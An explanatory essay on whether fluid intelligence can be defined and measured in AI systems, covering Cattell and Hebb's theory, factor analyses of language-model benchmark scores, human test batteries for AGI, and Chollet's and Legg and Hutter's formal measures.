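# Fluid intelligence in AI systems: whether it can be defined and measured, and whether AGI timelines should require it

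## Fluid and crystallised intelligence in people, and what an AGI timeline states

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned solution. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill one has acquired and can apply. Psychologists introduced the two terms in the 1940s to describe people. Writers on AI now also apply them to language models, which are commonly thought to know a great deal but cope badly with what is new to them. In spring 2026, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong asked another why, if current models have weak fluid intelligence, one would forecast an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that lacks it. The answer depends on what fluid intelligence means for a machine and on what event an AGI forecast is about.

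### Cattell's distinction

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence in 1943, in a paper on testing adult intelligence. Many existing tests depended on vocabulary and schooling, and he wanted one that did not. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, "new or old", which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Forming these habits required fluid ability, but using them no longer does. In a 1941 letter, Cattell compared crystallised ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living process once reached.

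The letter went to Donald Hebb, who recognised his own hypothesis in it. Hebb had spent two years in Montreal testing patients after brain surgery. One of them, R.M., had an operation on his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on tests with blocks and mazes. Hebb came to distinguish "intelligence A", direct intellectual power, from "intelligence B", the lasting changes in perception and habit that this power produces. Brown concludes from the correspondence that the theory was Hebb's and that Cattell renamed it. Cattell acknowledged in print that Hebb had stated two thirds of the theory, but later maintained that he had reached it independently.

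Hebb distinguished developing new patterns of response from using those already developed, and he denied that this was a distinction between intelligence and knowledge. Crystallised intelligence therefore includes methods and ways of seeing a problem, such as a chess player's ability to spot a weak square, as well as facts, such as a list of capital cities.

Two test items show the contrast. A matrix puzzle presents a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. The shape changes from circle to square to triangle across each row, and the number of shapes in each cell rises from one to three down the rows. The test-taker has to find both rules and pick the card with three triangles. A vocabulary question asks which of four words (*brief*, *thrifty*, *loud*, *generous*) is closest in meaning to *frugal*. Someone who has never seen the word *frugal* can do little but guess, whereas solving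 the matrix requires almost no information beyond what is on the page. The Kaufman Brief Intelligence Test, described in *Association of Sedentary Behavior with Brain Structure and Intelligence in Children*, has one section of each kind and reports a fluid score and a crystallised score. Many tasks draw on both kinds of intelligence. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* gives the example of naming as many words as possible from a given category.

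Whether an item calls for fluid ability also depends on who is taking it. A person who has worked through a thousand matrix puzzles has a stock of likely rules to try, and for that person the puzzle is partly a test of memory. Cattell and his colleagues knew this. In a formula that Brown reproduces, they wrote performance *P* on an intelligence test as

*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

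*G* is innate general ability, and *dG* is its development through the environment. The term *c* is how close the person's culture and training are to those of the test, and *t* is familiarity with tests. The terms *f* and *fv* are passing fluctuations in ability and in motivation, *e* is chance error, and *K* covers special abilities. Among pupils of one school, *c* and *t* may vary little, so differences in *P* reflect mostly the general-ability terms. A language model has read a large part of what people have written, including test-preparation books, so its *c* and *t* could be very large. One cannot tell from *P* alone which term accounts for its score.

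### From two abilities to a hierarchy

Cattell returned to the theory in 1963 with a paper subtitled "a critical experiment". Humphreys (1967) disputed it in *Critique of Cattell's "theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence"*. Meanwhile, John Horn, who had been Cattell's doctoral student, expanded the theory. Kyllonen's OECD chapter, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, recounts how Horn and Cattell set fluid and crystallised ability alongside other broad abilities in 1966. It describes how that line of work ended with a hierarchy of eight broad abilities, including short-term memory, processing speed and visual processing, above about 80 narrow ones.

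John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of testing and in 1993 proposed a three-layer model of intelligence. Narrow abilities such as induction are at the bottom, and eight broad abilities, including fluid and crystallised intelligence, are in the middle. At the top is a general factor, *g*, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across different tests. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this model with Cattell and Horn's, although Horn rejected *g* altogether. Kyllonen also reports that critics say CHC lists more abilities than the data justify and plays down a general factor that often explains more of the variation than the broad abilities do.

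All of these structures come from factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions underlying the correlations among many tests. The correlations run across people: those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In Kyllonen's summary, the general factor accounts for 30 to 70 per cent of the variance between persons in any test score. If everybody solved 20 of 30 matrix puzzles, they would all still be reasoning, but their scores would correlate with nothing and the method would find no factor in them. Fluid intelligence in Cattell's theory is likewise a dimension along which people differ. Even R.M.'s uneven profile was a set of positions relative to other people's averages. A factor therefore does not identify a mechanism inside one person's head, and it is even weaker evidence about a machine, which was not part of the comparison.

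The two abilities are also hard to separate in people. Kyllonen describes the general factor (*g*) as identical or nearly identical to fluid ability, and fluid and crystallised scores as highly correlated. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, point to many studies in which several factors describe the scores better than one does, but they also note that opponents reply that crystallised ability adds little to explaining how people differ once *g* is in the model.

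### Ageing and investment

Fluid and crystallised intelligence differ more clearly in how they change with age. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, average scores for vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly level from young adulthood into older age, while speed, memory and matrix-type abstract reasoning decline. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* reports that vocabulary grows until people reach their sixties. Fluid intelligence follows a less uniform pattern than the textbook version, since different fluid abilities peak at quite different ages, as *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* notes. Ghisletta and Lecerf add that most fluid tests are timed, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning in older people may be loss of speed.

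Cattell's investment theory explains why fluid and crystallised ability correlate so strongly even though they follow such different courses. In this theory, children use fluid ability to learn whatever they meet, such as a language, arithmetic or the rules of a game, and so develop crystallised skill. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites work according to which children from better-off homes have more opportunities to do this.

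The theory predicts that people with higher fluid ability will later gain more crystallised ability, but the evidence is mixed. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart, and found that earlier fluid scores did not significantly predict the change in crystallised scores. The study covered only one year of early adolescence, and it may have found no effect because most of the investing happens earlier. A study of preschool children, cited in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gives this explanation some support. Executive function (control of attention and working memory) at the start of the year predicted gains in vocabulary by its end, while vocabulary did not predict gains in executive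 function. But the same article lists other studies that found no effect or the reverse effect, and it describes a rival account, mutualism, in which the abilities help one another to grow.

Investment theory, which holds that people build skills by using fluid ability, would justify the everyday inference that a very skilled person must have had the ability to acquire those skills. An exam that tests the skills would then indirectly test the ability. Language models acquire their skills differently, so the inference needs separate support for them. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes its writer's former belief that human-level performance on the SAT, the American college admission test, would mean AGI. Models then did very well on the SAT but, according to the post, remained mediocre at many other tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist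 at the Santa Fe Institute, warns more generally in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine that gets a certain score cannot necessarily do what a person with a similar score could do.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model receives enormous amounts of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns facts, grammar, programming languages and many patterns of argument, since all of these help with prediction.

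Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, mostly ones whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. In this way the model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it, but only where there are tasks to practise on and a way to score them.

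In ordinary use the model's weights no longer change, but it can still reason at run time by writing, and recent models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One commenter on the 2026 post estimated that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, used 40,000 to 60,000 tokens on each puzzle of a kind that people can mostly solve at a glance. The model runs inside a harness, software that controls what information it receives, what it remembers and how it acts. The harness may let it run code, search the web or keep notes. Without such notes, a model that works out a new problem has to work it out again the next time it comes up.

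In language models, crystallised and fluid intelligence correspond only roughly to the weights and the reasoning at run time. *Knowledge, reasoning, and superintelligence* draws a similar parallel with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go. One part of AlphaGo proposed moves from learned patterns, and another searched ahead through possible continuations. The parallel is rough for language models because training also shapes how they reason, so a chain of intermediate steps may itself be a well-practised routine. Another commenter on the 2026 post makes a similar suggestion, and lists rules of thumb for exploring a problem among the things that training crystallises.

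### What a timeline states

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated event in AI development. A forecaster might give the event a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2028, 50 per cent by 2035 and 80 per cent by 2060, with the remaining 20 per cent covering later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Newspapers usually report only the median, which is the year at 50 per cent. These figures are meaningless unless the forecaster says what the event is. Milan observes in *AGI considered harmful* that people now routinely call AGI a poorly specified concept and then discuss their AGI timelines.

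An outcome definition defines the event by what the system gets done. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't specify how the systems do the work, so they would count even if they did it by substitution, using a vast store of learned skill where people would use fluid intelligence.

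An ability definition specifies a capacity the system must have. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* gives one in passing, describing a general intelligence as "capable of approaching a wide variety of novel problems". The average person meets that standard, but no individual meets OpenAI's definition, because nobody outperforms other humans at most kinds of work.

Some definitions belong partly to both groups. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on a scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman" by what they can do rather than how they do it. But their tasks include learning new skills, so the scale still covers something close to fluid intelligence as one kind of performance. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, rejects the idea of general intelligence, natural or artificial, because cognitive abilities can conflict. Young children,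 for example, learn fast but plan badly. If she is right, the single general capacity that some ability definitions require does not exist. Her objection does not affect outcome definitions, since one can still count the jobs AI systems do.

Adding fluid intelligence to an outcome definition can make the forecast date later but never earlier. Let *W* be the date at which AI systems can do most paid work, and *F* the date at which they have human-level fluid intelligence. A forecaster who requires both is forecasting the later date, max(*W*, *F*), so the probability that it has passed by any given year cannot be higher than the probability for *W* alone. If most paid work requires human-level fluid intelligence, *F* comes no later than *W* and the extra requirement changes nothing. It delays the date only to the extent that AI systems can do that work by substituting other abilities for fluid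 intelligence.

To use *F*, a forecaster needs a way to tell whether a system has fluid intelligence, and there are three candidate definitions. The first adapts the psychologists' method and treats fluid intelligence as a factor in test scores. Researchers would give many AI systems many tests and check whether the results on unfamiliar problems form a dimension separate from the results on knowledge. The second treats it as learning efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles with this definition in mind, and in a remark that Willison (2025) reproduces, he says that a system which passes the first set has shown something beyond "pure memorized skill". The third identifies fluid intelligence with the process that produces skills, so two systems with identical scores could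 differ in it if one had worked its skills out and the other had copied them from people who did.

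## Whether test scores of AI systems show a separate fluid factor

Since 2023, several groups have applied the psychologists' method to the test scores of language models. Most of them found one large general dimension, and none found convincing evidence of a separate fluid factor. But most of the tests they used reward knowledge, so they could easily have missed one.

### How factor analysis works

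Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The researcher computes the correlation between every pair of tests. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no such relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. Suppose a large group of people takes two puzzle tests and two knowledge tests, with these correlations:

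| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number series | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vocabulary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| History | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Here that sum gives all four tests the same weight and accounts for 70 per cent of the variation. (Every column adds up to 2.8, and 2.8 divided by four tests is 0.7. This shortcut works only because the columns have equal totals.) The researcher then looks for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this table it is the puzzle scores minus the knowledge scores, and it accounts for 20 per cent of the total variation. Two numbers per person, an overall level and a leaning towards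 puzzles or knowledge, therefore account for 90 per cent of the variation in the four scores.

If all six correlations had been 0.8, the overall level would have accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, and no particular leaning would have stood out in the rest. So a very large general dimension does not rule out a separate fluid factor. Testing for one means examining the variation that remains after the general dimension is removed.

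This procedure is principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the strict sense also allows for error, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains with the equation

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one test-taker's scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities, and *e* is the part of each score specific to that test, including luck. The table *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model fits well when such predictions match the observed correlations.

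An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which ability and checks whether the data fit that grouping. Researchers often choose the number of dimensions by parallel analysis, which keeps only dimensions larger than those found in a same-sized table of random numbers.

### What a fluid factor in AI would require

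A factor describes differences within a population, so the method needs many models that differ substantially. Public collections contain thousands of language models, but many are light modifications of one another, and near-copies add little information. Kearns also points out that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than any human population.

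For test scores to show a separate fluid factor, tests of unfamiliar problems must correlate more with one another than with tests of knowledge. Kearns illustrates this with mathematics. If scores on one mathematics test predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on history trivia, the data do not support a separate mathematical ability. Likewise, three puzzle tests that each correlate more with the knowledge tests than with one another do not form a fluid factor, even if their designers call them tests of fluid intelligence.

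Calling a factor "fluid intelligence" in the human sense requires measurement invariance as well, meaning that the items measure the same thing in models as in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it by the equation

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

where *x* is the score, *w* the level of the trait, *v* the group to which the test-taker belongs, and *F* the distribution of scores. The equation holds if a person and a model with the same level of ability have the same chance of getting each score. A model that reasons well but misreads the shapes in a matrix puzzle will score too low for its ability. One that met the puzzle in its training data will score too high.

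*Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, describes a weak form of invariance in which the loadings agree between the groups but the items may be harder for one of them. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), differences between groups' scores cannot be interpreted until researchers have demonstrated a strong form, in which the items are also equally hard for test-takers of equal ability. Researchers can look for a factor among models without demonstrating either form, but they need the strong form to say that a model has more or less fluid intelligence than a person.

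### The general dimension in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made an early analysis of this kind, on models released between mid-2021 and January 2023. Ruan and colleagues (2024) made another, mainly to predict how models would do on new tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the largest sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published in the journal *Intelligence*. More recent analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by Krakauer (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by the research organisation Epoch AI (a benchmark is a standard test for AI systems). The figures for Ruan, and the share of variation for Burnell, come from Kearns's summaries.

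| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variation the tests share |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |

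In people, the corresponding share is usually 40 to 50 per cent, according to Ilić and Gignac. The percentages in the table are only roughly comparable, because the groups used different methods and a narrow set of tests produces a higher figure than a varied one. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, for example. They also mention that tests with hundreds or thousands of items give very reliable scores, which raises correlations. When they used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

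Ilić and Gignac came closest to testing for a fluid factor directly. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Then they assigned the 12 tests to four broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects). This four-factor model failed because it produced negative values for two variances, which cannot be negative. A different structure fitted acceptably, with a general factor across all 12 tests and a narrower one shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The narrower factor looked like crystallised intelligence, and no separate fluid factor appeared.

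Their table of correlations helps explain this. Three tests represented fluid reasoning: elementary mathematics questions, school word problems called GSM8K, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. On average, these three correlate at 0.55 with one another but at 0.74 with the three knowledge tests. Unreliable scores cannot account for the whole difference, because HellaSwag and GSM8K are both extremely reliable and yet correlate at only 0.58. HellaSwag correlates at 0.83 or more with the knowledge tests, and it appears to measure mostly what a model knows about everyday life.

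The general factor in models might instead be fluid intelligence itself, since fluid ability and *g* nearly coincide in people. Ilić and Gignac don't conclude this, because they consider their fluid tests acceptable at best and had no matrix puzzles. The test with the highest loading on their general factor (0.96) combined questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics, which nobody could answer without having studied those subjects. They leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement. Krakauer overstates their conclusion by citing them as having decided on achievement. Half of the models whose size Ilić and Gignac knew had about 7 billion weights or fewer, so the sample is also weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

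### Scale as an explanation

The general dimension may also reflect only the size of the models. Suppose three models of increasing size score 40, 60 and 80 per cent on a knowledge test and 10, 30 and 50 per cent on a puzzle test, a correlation of 1. Four other models, all the same size, score 58, 60, 60 and 62 per cent on knowledge and 30, 28, 32 and 30 per cent on puzzles, a correlation of 0. Across all seven models the correlation is 0.99, because scores vary much more between sizes than within one size. A researcher who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that knowledge and puzzle-solving are a single ability, even though knowledge scores don't predict puzzle scores among the models of equal size.

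Kearns argues that factor studies of language models run into this problem, and that the abilities they extract are often proxies for model size. His method treats abilities as dependent on scale and scores as dependent on abilities, with room for error. On results from the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac also used, it fitted better than an ordinary factor model after he adjusted for the complexity of the statistical models, and the dominant factor disappeared.

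The direct evidence on size is less one-sided. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights correlates with the general factor at 0.54 and accounts for about a quarter of its variation. Some of the remaining variation may also reflect scale, because a model of a given size improves when it is trained on more text. Ilić and Gignac had no figures for the amount of training data. Kearns reports that in the Burnell study, the largest factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

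Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations between tests even if the tests have little else in common. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer subtracted the score expected from a model's release date on each test and analysed what remained. The largest dimension still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, down from 90, so general progress over time does not fully explain the correlations, at least for these 19 models. But adjusting for release date does not adequately adjust for model size, since companies often release small and large versions of a model together.

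Even a perfect correction for scale would not settle the question. Larger models might do better on every test because size gives them a general ability, and removing the effect of size would then remove that ability from the scores too. The same problem arises when comparing children of different ages. Vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed all improve between ages five and fifteen, and holding age constant removes both the coincidental correlations and any that come from general development.

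Epoch AI's analysis adds that benchmark scores could rise together because of what companies choose to work on. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

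The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of progress, combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them, and gives a higher number to models that do well on the harder ones. Epoch AI uses a single scale because scores on the benchmarks agree closely, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. But a single number cannot show a fluid factor even if there is one, because two models with the same number could differ in how much they rely on knowledge.

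### What remains beside the general dimension

The Burnell study found a reasoning factor that resembles a fluid factor, alongside factors for language modelling and comprehension. The reasoning factor covered mathematics problems and tasks that the first author had classified as inductive reasoning. It correlated at 0.51 with comprehension, which included tests of factual knowledge, so the two were related but distinct. According to Kearns, however, the factor model's fit was well below what social scientists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues expected with a sample of 29 language models. Mathematics problems are also a doubtful test of how systems handle unfamiliar tasks, because the systems have been trained on many such problems.

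Krakauer found a similar result in what remains after removing the general dimension. Scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions at 0.59, and school word problems correlated with short programming tasks at 0.53. He calls these pairs a reasoning group and an execution group. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he treats as a sign that the general dimension had masked specialisation. However, only the pattern of pairs is informative, because most of the negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the general dimension. When five tests weigh almost equally on that dimension, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so their correlations will average about −0.25 if the remainders vary by similar amounts.

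That pattern is unstable. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.13 among those from the following six months, and neither group had more than eight models. Both tests also require expert knowledge, so even a stable correlation between them might reflect that knowledge rather than an ability to solve novel problems.

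Krakauer's most suggestive result comes from models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell systems that write out long reasoning before they answer. Among these models, the general dimension shrinks to 64 per cent on a set of four tests, and another dimension appears, which he describes as depth of search against breadth of recall. This resembles the contrast between fluid and crystallised intelligence. But only four of these models had complete scores, which he says is too few to confirm a two-factor structure.

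In Epoch AI's larger collection, the next dimension after the general one is barely larger than random data would produce, and it has no obvious connection to novelty. Models that score high on it do relatively well on tasks that involve operating a computer or acting over many steps, and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five all belong to Anthropic's Claude family, which is why the title calls the dimension "Claudiness". The analysis treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software and its models have not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. A company's priorities can evidently create a factor. If several companies started training their models on abstract puzzles, a "puzzle factor" could appear too, but it would reflect training data rather than an ability to solve such puzzles without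 it.

Models' scores on matrix puzzles, the classic test of fluid intelligence, follow a different pattern from their scores on most benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of these puzzles as images. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 general benchmarks, but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test the learning of new rules. A separate fluid factor should produce this pattern, but the 0.87 figure rests on only six models, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99. Image puzzles also test visual perception, and the models sometimes reasoned about features that were not in the picture. When the researchers combined the matrix puzzles with tests of spatial memory and rule-switching, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the general average.

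In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, one dimension accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation across 83 models and six creative domains. After its developers statistically removed a measure of fluid reasoning, one dimension still accounted for 76.8 per cent of the remaining variation. They conclude that their creativity factor is not simply fluid reasoning. That seems right, but the result does not show how much of the original variation the fluid measure accounted for, or whether that measure would form a factor with other tests of unfamiliar problems.

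### A human test battery for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the structure of abilities from human psychology as given and scores machines on it, without looking for factors in their results. It defines AGI by ability, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent signifies AGI.

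On-the-spot reasoning is one of the ten, and corresponds closely to fluid intelligence. It covers novel problems that one cannot solve by relying only on "previously learned habits, schemas, and scripts". Its parts are deduction, induction, planning, understanding what others think, and working out an unstated rule from feedback. The scores, in percentage points, were:

| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
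|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning rose more than any other ability between the two models. By GPT-5 it was no longer the weakest ability, because both models scored zero on storing new information over the long term. This hardly fits the common description of language models as knowledgeable but unable to reason about anything new. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models and none for 2026 systems.

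The equal weights reflect a choice to favour breadth, not a factor analysis of AI systems. A system could score 90 per cent with no on-the-spot reasoning, but it would not count as AGI, which requires all ten abilities. A forecaster who uses the full definition therefore requires AI systems to have something like fluid intelligence, while one who extrapolates the total score towards, say, 90 per cent does not.

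The main objection is that a human test may not measure the same ability in a machine. *Position*, which appeared a few months before the definition, raises this objection to human tests in general and argues that if measurement invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups. Results from the matrix puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that it does fail. People averaged 81 per cent on the image version and about 44 per cent on a version made of letters and symbols, while the models did significantly better on the symbols than on the images. The comparison is rough, because the two versions contain different items and only nine people took each format of the symbolic one, but it is hard to attribute these opposite patterns to one ability that people and models share. Across the three kinds of test, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and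 Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the agreement was near zero or negative.

Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests because, they say, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that narrow tests of single abilities are better than broad tasks, which a system might solve by using a strong ability to make up for a missing one. Narrow tests limit this substitution. Their definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed list of questions, so testers can use better questions as they become available.

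These are good reasons to prefer such a battery to a university exam, but they do not establish invariance. A model can answer a narrow question on induction from memory if it was trained on enough similar ones. To show that the tests measure the same abilities in people and machines, researchers would need answers to the same items from many people and many distinct models. With scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, a correlation between on-the-spot reasoning and general knowledge would be meaningless, because any two points lie on a straight line.

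## Fluid intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A test score does not show whether a system worked out its answers or already had them, and factor analysis has not separated reasoning from recall in language models. The second definition of fluid intelligence, learning efficiency, compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed. This clearly distinguishes learning fast from knowing a lot. But whether a language model ranks above or below a person depends on how one counts pretraining, and the definition's author considers prior knowledge impractical to measure in full.

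### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He describes a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored situation. With an unlimited supply of situations, the program can master the game, but no amount of data will let it handle anything unlike what it has stored. Chollet accepts skill at chess as evidence of intelligence in people, but not in machines, which may have acquired the skill differently.

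Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. The definition covers memory and methods of learning as well as fluid intelligence in the narrow sense. He presents the ARC puzzles, his attempt to apply it, as a test of general fluid intelligence. For a system that has to reach a fixed level of skill on each task, his formula is

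*I* = average over all *T* of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

where the sum runs over the courses of training *C* that bring the system to the required level.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T* | A task in the chosen range, such as a board game |
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as having learned the task |
| *ω* | The value that the evaluator places on reaching that level |
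| *p*(*C*) | The probability that training takes the course *C* |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution neither the system's starting state nor its training supplies |
| *P* | Priors, or how much of the solution the system had at the start |
| *E* | Experience, or how much relevant new information training supplies |

A system that learns a task only half the time gets about half the credit, because failed courses of training add nothing to the sum.

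*GD*, *P* and *E* are all defined in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a few words of code can print them, whereas a million random digits have high complexity. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough is 1,000 bits long. If the program needs only 800 bits when it can draw on what the system contains before training, the system's priors supply 200 bits, and *P* is 0.2. Experience (*E*) is the sum of the further bits that each training example saves, also divided by 1,000. Irrelevant or repeated information adds nothing, so if a fast learner absorbs everything useful from the first ten examples, the next 90 don't count toward its experience. They do count for a slow learner that needs all 100.

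Generalisation difficulty is how much of a task's solution remains to be found, given the initial system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained.) The simplest program can fail on new cases. In one of his examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

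Suppose a person starts with 20 per cent of the solution to a game and gets another 30 per cent from practice, while a language model starts with 90 per cent and gets 5 per cent from practice. If both reach the required level, the person must have found the remaining 50 per cent independently, and the model the remaining 5 per cent. If these remainders are the generalisation difficulty, the person's ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the model's is 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05.

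Prior knowledge thus lowers the score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing the numerator. A system that can already do a task scores close to zero on it, however well it performs. So a low score can mean either that the system learns badly or that it had almost nothing left to learn, and only testing it on tasks outside its knowledge can show which.

### Measures that reward results

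Twelve years earlier, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*μ*, *π*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or situation that gives the agent observations and rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, with a maximum of 1. *K* is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. For example, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

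Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it could get some reward in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in decision-making but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

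Universal intelligence rewards fast learning, because an agent loses reward while it is working out what to do. But it does not adjust for what the agent already knew. Suppose an environment has 100 rounds, each worth 0.01 for a correct answer. An agent that needs ten rounds to discover the rule earns 0.90. An agent whose designer wrote in the rule earns 1.00 and ranks higher. Under Chollet's formula, the second agent would score almost nothing for this task. Legg and Hutter say they do not care how an agent works inside as long as it performs well in many environments. Like an outcome definition of AGI, their measure would let a system score well by substitution, using a very large store of learned skill.

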